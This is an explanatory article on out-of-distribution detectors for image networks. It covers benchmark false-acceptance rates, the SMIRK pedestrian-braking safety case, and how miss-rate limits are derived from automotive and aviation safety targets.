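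The usual measure is FPR95, the share of unknown images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar test images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) used 48,365 familiar images. At the 95% threshold, one detector rejected about 2,400 of these and accepted about 426 of 655 unknown images, an FPR95 of 65%.

### Current rates

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight networks trained to recognise the ImageNet classes. For each set, the table gives the lowest false-acceptance rate any detector reached with the older network ResNet-50 and with EVA02-L, which had the lowest average.

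| Unknown images | Content | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Plants | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Hand-checked objects outside the familiar classes | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Categories from ImageNet-21K | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Images that ImageNet itself had mislabelled | 80.2% | 65.0% |

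Changing the network from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L cuts the share of plants that the same pool of detectors accepts from 31% to about 1%. Mahalanobis++ was the best detector for EVA02-L on four of the six sets, including NINCO. It is a 2025 refinement of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales every image's features to the same length.

Some of EVA02-L's advantage may not carry over to a product. Its training data also included ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's categories, so it probably contained many of these "unknown" objects with their correct labels. A new type of road vehicle would not be in any network's training data. The table also shows the best detector for each set, chosen after the results were known, whereas a builder has to choose one detector in advance.

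Errors in the test sets, by contrast, raise the measured rates. Some supposedly unknown images contain a familiar object, and correctly accepting one is counted as a false acceptance. Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the test on samples from eleven sets from which other researchers had removed these images. With EVA02-L, the average of the best rates fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, and the rate for Textures fell from 21.2% to 9.7%. However, the samples are small. The cleaned rate for plants is 0.5%, or about two acceptances among 383 images, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate as high as 1.6%.

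Fi-ImageNet-1k, the hardest set, consists of images that ImageNet's annotators mislabelled, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators review 2,597 doubtful images, using reverse image search and a language model's descriptions as evidence, and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside ImageNet's thousand classes. The set is deliberately extreme, because people had already mistaken these objects for members of those classes.

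The researchers also tested vision-language models, which can compare an image with written names. The detector rejects an image when too much of its similarity falls on names outside the familiar classes. The best false-acceptance rate was about 51% when a language model supplied those names by listing close relatives of each familiar class, and 6% when the researchers supplied the correct names of the unknown objects. The model could tell the objects apart when given the right names, but nobody can supply those names for objects they have not anticipated.

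In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) suggest why similar unknowns are so difficult to detect. A network recognises a class by a group of features that are usually active together. Very different images mostly fail to activate the features of their assigned class, while similar unknowns activate them almost as strongly as real members do. Shin and Kim therefore measure whether the features are active in the usual proportions for that class, and add the result to an existing detector's score. This improved the separation of similar unknowns in all 126 combinations of detector and network they tried.

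Their FPR95 figures don't belong in the table above because Shin and Kim, like OpenOOD v1.5, call familiar images "negatives". Their FPR95 is therefore the share of familiar images that the detector refuses when it catches 95% of the unknowns. With ResNet-50, one of their better combinations refuses 61% of familiar images to catch 95% of similar unknowns, and 19% to catch 95% of very different ones. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 70% for SSB-hard and 15% for iNaturalist with another network, Swin-T. Its baseline figures match Shin and Kim's, so it probably uses the same calculation.

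The choice of calculation hardly matters when the unknown images are different enough from the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 0.00% when the familiar images are CIFAR-10's photographs and the unknowns are handwritten digits. The rate is 37% when the unknowns come from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes.

### Why researchers use 95%

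Researchers need a common threshold rule because otherwise one detector could look better than another by rejecting more images. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images works, as would 90% or 99%. Nobody derived the 95% figure from a hazard or from the consequences of a false alarm.

A detector's false-acceptance rate can change greatly with the product's limit on false rejections. Suppose familiar and unknown scores follow bell curves of equal width, and a detector accepts 33% of unknown images at the 95% threshold, as the best one did on SSB-hard. If a vehicle's builders can allow only 0.05% false rejections, they have to loosen the threshold until the detector accepts about 89% of those unknowns. A service that can send 20% of familiar images to a person could tighten the threshold and accept only about 11%. Under the same assumption, the 1.2% rate for plants rises to 27%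 at the vehicle's threshold. Real scores follow bell curves only roughly, so engineers have to measure the rate at the threshold they will use.

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that tunes detectors, including their thresholds, to meet a goal the user sets, such as catching as many blurry images as possible while still accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. The tool reports results separately for each kind of unknown input.

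An average over several kinds of unknown input can hide a detector's total failure on one of them. Azeem and colleagues report an example from a network trained on handwritten digits. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random unknown image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. GradNorm had the highest AUROC of any detector on digits with added noise, at 89%. On digits with inverted colours, its AUROC rounded to zero, so it scored nearly every inverted digit as more familiar than nearly every normal one.

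AUROC also does not show how many unknowns get through at a particular threshold. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests with EVA02-L, the best AUROC on SSB-hard was 92.7%, yet a third of the unknown images passed the 95% threshold.

### Unknown images used for tuning

Developers sometimes fit a detector on unknown images and then test it on other images from the same set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how misleading this can be. They fitted detectors on some sets of unknown images, then tested them on further images from one of those sets and on a set withheld entirely.

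The detector fitted to the network's full list of features had largely learned to recognise particular collections of photographs. With ImageNet as the familiar set, a simple score that needs no unknown images had an AUROC of 89.1%. The fitted detector reached 98.9% on further images from the unknown sets used to fit it but only 91.7% on a withheld set, so about three quarters of its apparent gain over the simple score disappeared. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it reached 94.5% on further images from the same sets but only 74.7% on a withheld one, worse than the simple score's 80.8%.

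Most standard benchmark results avoid this problem because researchers typically use OpenOOD's reserved images only to choose one or two settings. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they chose a single constant that way. The risk is greater for a company that trains a detector on its own collection of rare events. To get a realistic estimate, it should withhold whole sources, such as every image from one site or one season, instead of a random tenth of the images.

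### What a perfect detector would miss

Even with a false-acceptance rate of zero, the model would still make mistakes on familiar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They used three collections of small images as familiar data and paired each with nine unknown sets. Three of these sets contained new classes, three contained familiar images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained familiar images altered by an attack designed to fool the network. Testing each pairing on two networks gave 54 test cases.

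Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which images were unknown, and measured the share of the network's errors it caught. On the new-class tests, the median share was below 93%, so even a perfect detector let through more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these tests. The share was smaller still for the altered and attacked images.

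The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. Its rejections of new-class images were all justified, because the network had no label for those classes. But at the brightness setting used in the experiment, one network still classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a perfect detector would discard all of those answers. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a very good detection score can give a false impression of safety.

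The 7% depends on the mix of test images and would probably be much higher in service. Suppose the network gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong, about its error rate on unaltered images. In a test with 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes, it makes 630 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect detector of new classes catches 94% of all errors. If only 100 images come from new classes, that detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

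Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors by how well they spotted unknown images, which is the usual comparison, and by how many of the network's errors they caught. The two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an image only if the network's features fall within the ranges seen in training, caught the largest share of errors, but the usual comparison did not reveal this. When they left misclassified training images out of those ranges, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

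Like Ferreira and colleagues, they want monitors judged by the errors they catch. A builder who judges monitors this way should still report results on unknown inputs separately. Mistakes on familiar inputs are usually far more common, so a monitor could score well overall while missing every new type of vehicle.

### Limiting errors among accepted inputs

If errors are what matters, a requirement can limit them directly. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, start from a maximum error rate, ε, for a system in its operating domain. They propose four requirements:

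1. The detector accepts only inputs inside the operating domain.
2. If the system reports that it is uncertain, its output counts as correct.
3. When the system is certain, it is wrong less often than ε.
4. The detector refuses every input on which the network is uncertain.

Cheng and colleagues argue that requirements 2 and 3 together keep the total error rate below ε, because every input is either certain or uncertain. The arithmetic is

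$$P(\text{error}) = P(\text{uncertain}) \times 0 + P(\text{certain}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{certain}) < \varepsilon$$

This works, but the zero error rate comes from requirement 2, which counts every report of uncertainty as correct whatever the machine does next, so a system that is always uncertain has an error rate of zero. The requirements also do not limit refusals, so a detector that refuses everything meets requirements 1 and 4.

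The argument also doesn't limit the error rate among the inputs the detector accepts. Suppose the network is certain about 1,000 inputs and wrong about five of them, an error rate of 0.5%, which is below an ε of 1%. The detector accepts 100 of the 1,000, including all five errors. Every requirement holds, yet 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. The total number of errors hasn't risen, but acceptance doesn't mean that an answer is at least 99% reliable.

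Cheng and colleagues also suggest testing more directly whether the network's error rate is below ε on the inputs the detector accepts. This avoids the problem and seems to be the best part of the proposal. It measures mistakes on familiar inputs and falsely accepted unknowns together, without requiring a precise definition of "unknown".

A limit on the average error rate can still miss failures on rare unknown inputs. If the allowed error rate ε is 1% and one input in 10,000 is unknown, a detector that accepts every unknown adds at most about 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, so the system passes the test almost as easily as it would with a perfect detector. When unknown inputs are rare but especially dangerous, builders need a separate limit for them, or an ε so small that accepting a few unknowns would push the error rate above it.

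Collecting the evidence is difficult too. Cheng and colleagues suggest first selling the sensors as part of a driver-assistance system and recording a year of ordinary driving, including trips outside the domain planned for the automated version. They also warn against domains that a detector cannot recognise from its input. For example, if a car is allowed to drive itself only in Munich, an image-based detector is unlikely to distinguish Munich from other German cities.

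### Predicting when a detector of people will fail

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured something close to Cheng and colleagues' error rate among accepted inputs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, they trained a monitor to predict when YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images, has missed a person. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it, and used about 64,000 labelled photographs from the COCO collection for training and tuning. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and learns to make the two sets of features agree on safe images and disagree on unsafe ones.

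The test used 2,693 other photographs containing 10,777 people. Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor for a 5% false-alarm rate, so that it would refuse about one in 20 safe images. They then measured YOLOv8's recall, the share of people it found, in the images the monitor accepted.

| Method | Recall, ordinary photographs | Average recall, six unfamiliar image types |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.3% | 29.1% |
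| GRAM (OOD method) | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| Nearest neighbours (OOD method) | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM (OOD method) | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the OOD methods did little better than having no monitor, because they look for unfamiliar images and YOLOv8 was missing people in familiar kinds of image. The new monitor cut the share of people missed from 35.7% to 15.5%.

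The comparison is uneven, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because their monitor was trained on labelled failures while the OOD methods were trained only on safe images. A simpler classifier trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1%. An ordinary classifier that used both networks' features, in place of the comparison step, reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining the labels with YOLOv8's features.

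The advantage shrank on unfamiliar images such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos, where recall averaged 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and novel images, which contradicts its results. On sketches, two OOD methods and a DINO-based variant of one of them did better than the new monitor. In bad weather, which is more relevant to a vehicle, the monitor raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4%. A builder could reasonably use both kinds of check, since a failure predictor learns from known failures and may miss new ones.

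Even 84.5% would be far too low for a vehicle that relied on this network alone, because the system would miss about one person in six in the images it accepted. Builders would also need to know how many images the monitor rejects in total. The photographs contain four people on average, and YOLOv8 misses more than a third of them, so unsafe images must be common. A monitor that catches most unsafe images will trigger the fallback often, even with few false alarms.

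### Using a benchmark rate in the risk chain

Builders can use a benchmark rate as the false-acceptance rate in an early estimate if they state which unknown inputs it represents. The vehicle in the earlier worked example meets one unknown input every 100 hours, and its other factors are 20% and 10%. It would cause 2.4 harmful events per million hours at the 1.2% rate for plants and 130 at the 65% rate for Fi-ImageNet-1k, both above the target of 0.1.

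Such an estimate can also show that a plan is unrealistic. If builders assume in their safety case that a camera-based detector accepts only 0.05% of similar unknowns, they are claiming a rate more than 300 times lower than the best result on NINCO. They would need strong evidence from their own machine for that claim.

Image benchmarks provide none of the other factors in the chain. They also can't provide a false-acceptance rate per encounter, because they use still photographs. Measuring that rate requires image sequences from the machine's own camera, such as a landing system's footage of runway approaches.

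An early estimate can still help decide where to focus effort. Without a detector, the vehicle would meet its target only if its later layers failed in no more than one case in 20,000. A detector that accepts 33% of unknown inputs, the best rate on SSB-hard, relaxes that limit to about one in 6,600. If the vehicle's unknown inputs are like those in SSB-hard, the other layers still have to provide nearly all the protection.

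## Automatic braking for pedestrians: the SMIRK safety case

Few developers publish how they decided what an out-of-distribution detector may let through. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) did so for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. They released its code, data and complete safety case with *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, so anyone can see where the limits came from and check the results against them. The detector brought SMIRK's false alarms below the limit but also made it miss far more people. Nearly all of these misses were in images of a single construction worker.

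### From the radar to the brakes

SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately easy. The car drives on a rural road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian or object ahead. Suppose a pyramid, one of the simple shapes in the tests, slides onto the road.

1. The radar detects the pyramid. SMIRK calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the pyramid keep their speed and direction. If the answer is under four seconds, it sends the latest camera image to the next step.
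2. YOLOv5, a predecessor of YOLOv8, searches the image for a pedestrian. If it finds none, SMIRK does nothing. Suppose it mistakes the pyramid for a person, with a confidence above the threshold of 0.448.
3. SMIRK cuts out the part of the image that contains the supposed person and passes it to an autoencoder, which is the OOD detector. It compresses the picture to about 3% of its size, and SMIRK rejects the object if the mean squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.004.
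4. A rule check looks for physical nonsense, such as a pedestrian who is flying.
5. If the object passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full power.

Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for good, whatever later images show.

The vehicle in the earlier worked example stops when its detector rejects something. In SMIRK, a rejection instead prevents automatic braking and leaves the driver in charge. A false acceptance can therefore make the car brake for a pyramid, and a false rejection can keep it from braking for a person.

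Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a pyramid takes up so few pixels that it barely changed the reconstruction error. They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the object, and stretching the crop to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. Because the final detector's input largely excludes the surrounding scene, a real car would need a separate check to detect when it has left its operating domain.

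### Two hazards and one driver

In its hazard analysis, the team identified two ways SMIRK can cause harm. It can miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It can also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it.

There is good reason to worry about ghost braking in a driver-assistance system, because it adds a danger that an ordinary car does not have. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver is in roughly the same position as in a car without it, provided they have not come to rely on the system.

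Emergency braking is useful mainly when the driver has failed to react, and in those cases the driver is a poor fallback. The argument that a missed pedestrian is highly controllable is therefore weak for the encounters in which the system is needed, although it is fair for the average encounter.

The ghost-braking hazard is also a poor match for the operating domain, because its usual danger is a rear-end collision and SMIRK's domain contains no other traffic. The team was presumably thinking ahead to real roads.

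### Where the limits came from

Borg and colleagues built the safety case by following AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument supported by documents, 34 in all.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires measurable limits but leaves developers to choose them. It warns that developers generally cannot measure risk directly from a model, so they have to translate safety into measures such as the share of people the model finds. One example requirement is that a component identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93".

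SMIRK's 93% comes from that illustration. The other limits draw on two papers. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets out requirements for a self-driving car approaching a British pedestrian crossing. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposes a common set of tests for comparing OOD detectors.

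| SMIRK's limit | Stated origin |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | The example in AMLAS |
| Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | Inspired by Henriksson and colleagues |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | Inspired by Henriksson and colleagues |
| In 99% of five-image sequences, miss a pedestrian in at most one image | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
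| Locate pedestrians to within 50 cm | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |

Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 metres as the distance at which a car travelling at 60 km/h must decide to stop if it is to stop comfortably. They assumed that the car slows by 20 km/h each second, so braking takes 25 metres and leaves about a second and a half for detection and reaction. SMIRK's range of 80 metres fits its four-second rule, because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds.

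The error rates have no such basis. The safety case does not derive 7% or 0.1% from a tolerable number of crashes. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could achieve 93%, first in a feasibility study and later in system tests, but this shows only that the limit is attainable. The 7% may simply be 100% minus 93%. The crossing study could not have supplied a limit for ghost braking, because Gauerhof and colleagues explicitly left unnecessary stops out of their analysis.

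A number borrowed from one system can also mean something different in another. Gauerhof and colleagues allowed one miss in five images because the next component in their car ignores changes that last a single image. Their camera takes 30 images a second, so five images last a sixth of a second. SMIRK processes ten images a second, so five images last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost ten metres.

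### What the autoencoder changed

Borg and colleagues divided their simulated figures among three data sets. The developers trained SMIRK on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, plus a cylinder. Their internal tests used a different man and woman, a sphere and a cone. Engineers who had taken no part in development then tested it on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

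| Measure in the independent test | Limit | Without the autoencoder | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

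SMIRK exceeded its limit on false positives by a factor of two without the autoencoder. Adding the autoencoder cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, well inside the limit.

The last row has two limits because the safety case is inconsistent. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences must pass, so at most 1% can fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK's failure rate of 2.3% is within the table's limit but above the written one. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but it doesn't meet this one as they wrote it.

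A false positive here is any predicted box that overlaps the true outline of a pedestrian by less than half, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. It may be a box around a pyramid, or a badly drawn box around a real person, for whom braking is the right response. Since the autoencoder rejected every shape, all 23 remaining false positives were boxes around people, and none would have caused ghost braking.

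Within 80 metres, about 306 of the original 330 false positives must have been shapes. Borg and colleagues say that pyramids and children contributed roughly equally to the 330, but their own breakdown places 507 of the children's 512 false positives more than 80 metres away, where the limit does not apply. This makes the autoencoder look better, since it removed more than 300 genuine mistakes.

The limit is set as a share of all images, which makes the error rate look low because nearly all of them contain a pedestrian. Only 5,880 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres have no pedestrian. The 306 mistaken shapes are 0.19% of all images but 5.2% of those without a pedestrian. The rate for images with shapes is probably higher still, because some of the 5,880 may show an empty road, as most of the pedestrian-free images in the development data did.

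A limit of 0.1% per image would have allowed 158 false positives in this test. If shapes had caused all of them, SMIRK could have passed while mistaking a shape for a person in 2.7% of the pedestrian-free images. A shape that stays on a collision course for four seconds appears in 40 images, and a single acceptance is enough to trigger the brakes. At that rate, if errors were independent, SMIRK would brake for about two in three such shapes. Errors in neighbouring images are rarely independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it is hard to tell from the 0.1% limit how often a driver would experience ghost braking.

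### The construction worker

The autoencoder removed 307 false positives within 80 metres and caused 2,762 new misses. Nearly all of the new misses involve the same figure.

| Figure in the independent test | Misses without the autoencoder, all distances | Misses with it |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The only man in the independent test, a construction worker, accounts for 2,546 of the new misses, or 92%. No construction worker appears in the development data, so these misses probably reflect his unfamiliar appearance rather than a problem with men in general. The results table labels his row only as "males". The internal test supports this explanation, because it contained a different man, in business casual clothes, and the autoencoder added only ten misses among men.

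The businesswoman and the child were also absent from the development data, so absence alone cannot fully explain the worker's result. The difference is presumably his clothing. An autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct casual and business clothes may reconstruct work clothes badly, and SMIRK then treats the man as an unfamiliar object. In one sense the detector worked as designed, since the worker was unlike the training data, but he was also a person on the road, in a job that often puts people there.

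The paper gives the number of misses within 50 metres as both 2,927 and 2,972, which has to be resolved before anyone can check the worker against the 7% limit. The right number is 2,927, because adding it to the number of pedestrians found within 50 metres gives the correct number of pedestrian images for that range. Adding 2,972 to the number found within 80 metres gives the correct total for the 80-metre range, and the difference of 45 matches the number of misses the paper reports beyond 50 metres. Someone evidently copied the 80-metre total into the 50-metre row.

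Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, 249 were of the child and at most 87 were of the woman, which leaves about 2,590 for the construction worker. Each pedestrian appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so with the autoencoder switched on, SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 9% of them, above the 7% limit that it meets on average. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK meets its limits for what they call the most troublesome group, but they chose the children, most of whose misses occur more than 80 metres away.

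Adding the autoencoder did not change the number of misses beyond 50 metres, so every new miss happened at closer range, where the car has the least time left to brake.

The misses also come in runs. SMIRK with the autoencoder missed about 2% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The measured figure is 2.3%, about six times as high. After a miss, the next image often has the same problem, so it can't be relied on to correct the error. SMIRK's rule that a rejected object stays rejected removes any chance of correction.

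A developer who had seen only the internal test would have had no warning of the false-rejection problem. In that test, the autoencoder cut false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and raised misses within 50 metres only from 173 to 193. The false-rejection rate depended almost entirely on which pedestrians were in the test set, and three figures are too few to estimate the rate for people on real roads.

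### How far the tests reach

Borg and colleagues also ran the complete system in the simulator. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK began braking at the first possible image every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had no time to slow down. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. SMIRK ignored the shape in all 13 scenarios that included one. Repeat runs with slightly different speeds and distances were also successful.

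Four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios feature the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a system that failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters would still pass four independent tests about 69% of the time.

The evidence on shapes is also limited. In the independent test, the autoencoder rejected all of the roughly 306 shape images that reached it within 80 metres. These images come from at most 40 short sequences of two smooth geometric shapes, so they amount to far fewer than 306 independent tests. They therefore can't establish the false-acceptance rate of at most about 1% that, by the earlier arithmetic, 306 independent tests without a failure would support.

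The data contain only five kinds of unknown object: spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The developers found that the pedestrian detector could tell people from shapes only if its training images included cylinders. They also set the autoencoder's threshold so that it rejected roughly as many validation images as there were cylinders. The cubes and pyramids in the final test were new, but they resemble a cylinder much more than a deer or a scarecrow does. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated world contains only what they put in it, and that only the clouds vary. They also gave every shape the same simplified radar signature.

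The team switched the autoencoder off within 10 metres. In validation images it could not reliably separate cylinders from people at short distances, probably because few training images show anyone so near. A car moving faster than 9 km/h will be more than 10 metres from a stationary object when the time to collision falls below four seconds, so the autoencoder is usually still active at that point. The lack of a detector at close range matters at walking pace and for objects that enter the car's path suddenly from the side.

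### Braking when the image is unfamiliar

*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) uses the opposite arrangement. Its simulated car brakes if either the object detector finds an obstacle or the OOD detector classifies the image as unfamiliar. A false acceptance can therefore leave a real obstacle undetected, and a false rejection causes needless braking.

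They also dealt with a problem that SMIRK's safety case barely covers. The object detector and the OOD detector share one small graphics processor, and each has to finish before a deadline. A larger input image makes a network more accurate but slower, and a network's output is useless if it arrives late. Adding an OOD detector can therefore make the car less safe by taking processing time from the object detector.

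Yuhas and Easwaran chose the design with the lowest risk, which they calculated per image as

$$R = 3 \times P(\text{no braking for a hazard}) + 1 \times P(\text{braking without a hazard})$$

The weights reflect the researchers' judgement that failing to brake can cause a head-on collision, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. The researchers trained both networks on simulated city driving with little or no rain and treated heavier rain as unknown. A search procedure then tried combinations of image sizes, detector types and thresholds, and discarded any design that used more computing time than the original system.

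At four images a second, the best system without an OOD detector had a risk of 0.63. The best combined system had a risk of 0.21, a reduction of two thirds. (The abstract's "42.3%" is the difference between the two scores.) Adding the OOD detector meant reducing the object detector's input from 192 to 160 pixels a side. The search also favoured an OOD detector that only compresses the image over one that also rebuilds it, as SMIRK's does, because rebuilding took so long that the detector often missed its deadline. At five images a second, no combination met the constraints.

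The scores apply only to this experiment. Eight of the ten rain levels in the data count as unknown, so heavy rain is far more common than on most roads, which raises the benefit of detecting it. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking, which would matter more in a car that usually drives in good weather. Yuhas and Easwaran say their estimate is invalid if the data do not match the conditions in service. They also treat successive images as independent, which they admit is unrealistic for rain.

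Even so, a weighted sum shows a trade-off that SMIRK's separate limits do not. In SMIRK's independent test, the autoencoder removed false detections from about 5% of the images without a pedestrian and added misses to 1.8% of the images with one. If a miss counts three times as much as needless braking, these effects cancel when the radar flags about as many images of other objects, such as animals, boxes and traffic cones, as of pedestrians. The autoencoder does more good than harm only if the proportion of other objects is higher than that. SMIRK's safety case doesn't estimate this proportion for a real road, so nobody can tell whether the autoencoder makes the car safer, even though it brings the false positives within their limit.

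### Choosing a threshold from an accepted error rate

The paper by Henriksson and colleagues that inspired two of SMIRK's limits also describes how to connect a detector's threshold to a requirement by plotting risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of all inputs the detector accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs the model gets wrong. As the threshold gets stricter, coverage falls, and risk should fall with it.

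An engineer who can tolerate errors in 2% of accepted images finds the point on the curve where risk is 2% and reads off the coverage. If coverage is 90%, the system must have a fallback for the other 10% of images. Jens Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, develops this approach further and presents the accepted risk as the link to safety requirements. Cheng and colleagues suggested testing the same quantity, the error rate among accepted inputs, but the curve also shows how many more inputs the system must reject for each reduction in risk.

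The curve depends heavily on the share of unknown images in the test. Henriksson and colleagues tested a network that classified 91.9% of familiar images correctly, using 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unknown images, and counted every accepted unknown as an error. With no detector, the risk in that test is 54%. If 1% of the images were unknown, the risk would be 9%. An engineer has to redraw the curve for the expected share of unknown inputs before using it to choose a threshold.

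A stricter threshold also does not always achieve the required risk. In the same experiment, the detector used the network's own confidence, and the network made some errors even on the images where it was most confident. No threshold would have met a requirement below the error rate on those images.

"Risk" in this method means the rate of wrong answers, regardless of their consequences. For SMIRK, a refusal can be as dangerous as a wrong answer, because refusing a real pedestrian means not braking. A risk-coverage curve would count the construction worker only as lost coverage. The method suits systems whose fallback is safe, but the engineer still has to justify the 2%.

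### What the car standards require

Borg and colleagues summarise ISO 21448 as a process in which a manufacturer specifies the function, analyses the risks and looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. The manufacturer then tests the car in known hazardous scenarios and searches for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, it changes the design and repeats the process. The standard leaves each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

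ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document on artificial intelligence, was still in preparation when the SMIRK safety case appeared. ISO published the document in December 2024. Manufacturers that follow it derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle, specify and check the data, support the result with an assurance argument, and keep monitoring the component in service. AMLAS includes many of the same steps.

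Neither document sets a permitted false-acceptance rate for an OOD detector. The numbers in ISO 21448's worked examples are not binding. A manufacturer that wanted to reuse SMIRK's 0.1% would have to estimate how many crashes that rate would cause on roads with other traffic, which SMIRK's safety case does not do.

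## Aircraft: from a failure target per flight to a miss rate per image

Aircraft engineers start with a maximum tolerable rate for each kind of failure, which SMIRK's developers did not have. They grade a failure by the worst effect it could credibly have, and the limit gets stricter as the effect gets worse. For large aeroplanes, the usual scale runs from one failure in 1,000 flight hours to one in a billion.

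| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

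Engineers divide each target among the parts that could cause the failure. Traditionally, only hardware gets a share. Aviation standards assign software no failure rate and instead require stricter development for more dangerous functions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) argues that a neural network can have a failure rate. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, but some images arrive more often than others. Its failure rate is how often it receives an image it gets wrong.

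Pai then derives a miss rate of about 12% per image from a failure target per flight hour. The calculation assumes that misses are independent and that every image is familiar, so it leaves unfamiliar images, the hardest part of the problem, to an OOD detector.

### From flight hours to a single sign

Pai's example is a camera system, designed by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The system can also brake, but Pai considers only the warning. Pilots are supposed to notice the signs themselves, so the warning is a backup and its failure counts as minor, with a target of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

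A fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures can combine into a larger one, gives missed signs a share of 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight lasts four hours, so this is 1 in 10,000 per hour, a tenth of the total. An aircraft meets an average of two no-entry signs per flight, so halving the share gives a limit of 2 in 10,000 per sign, although Pai describes it as a limit per taxi operation.

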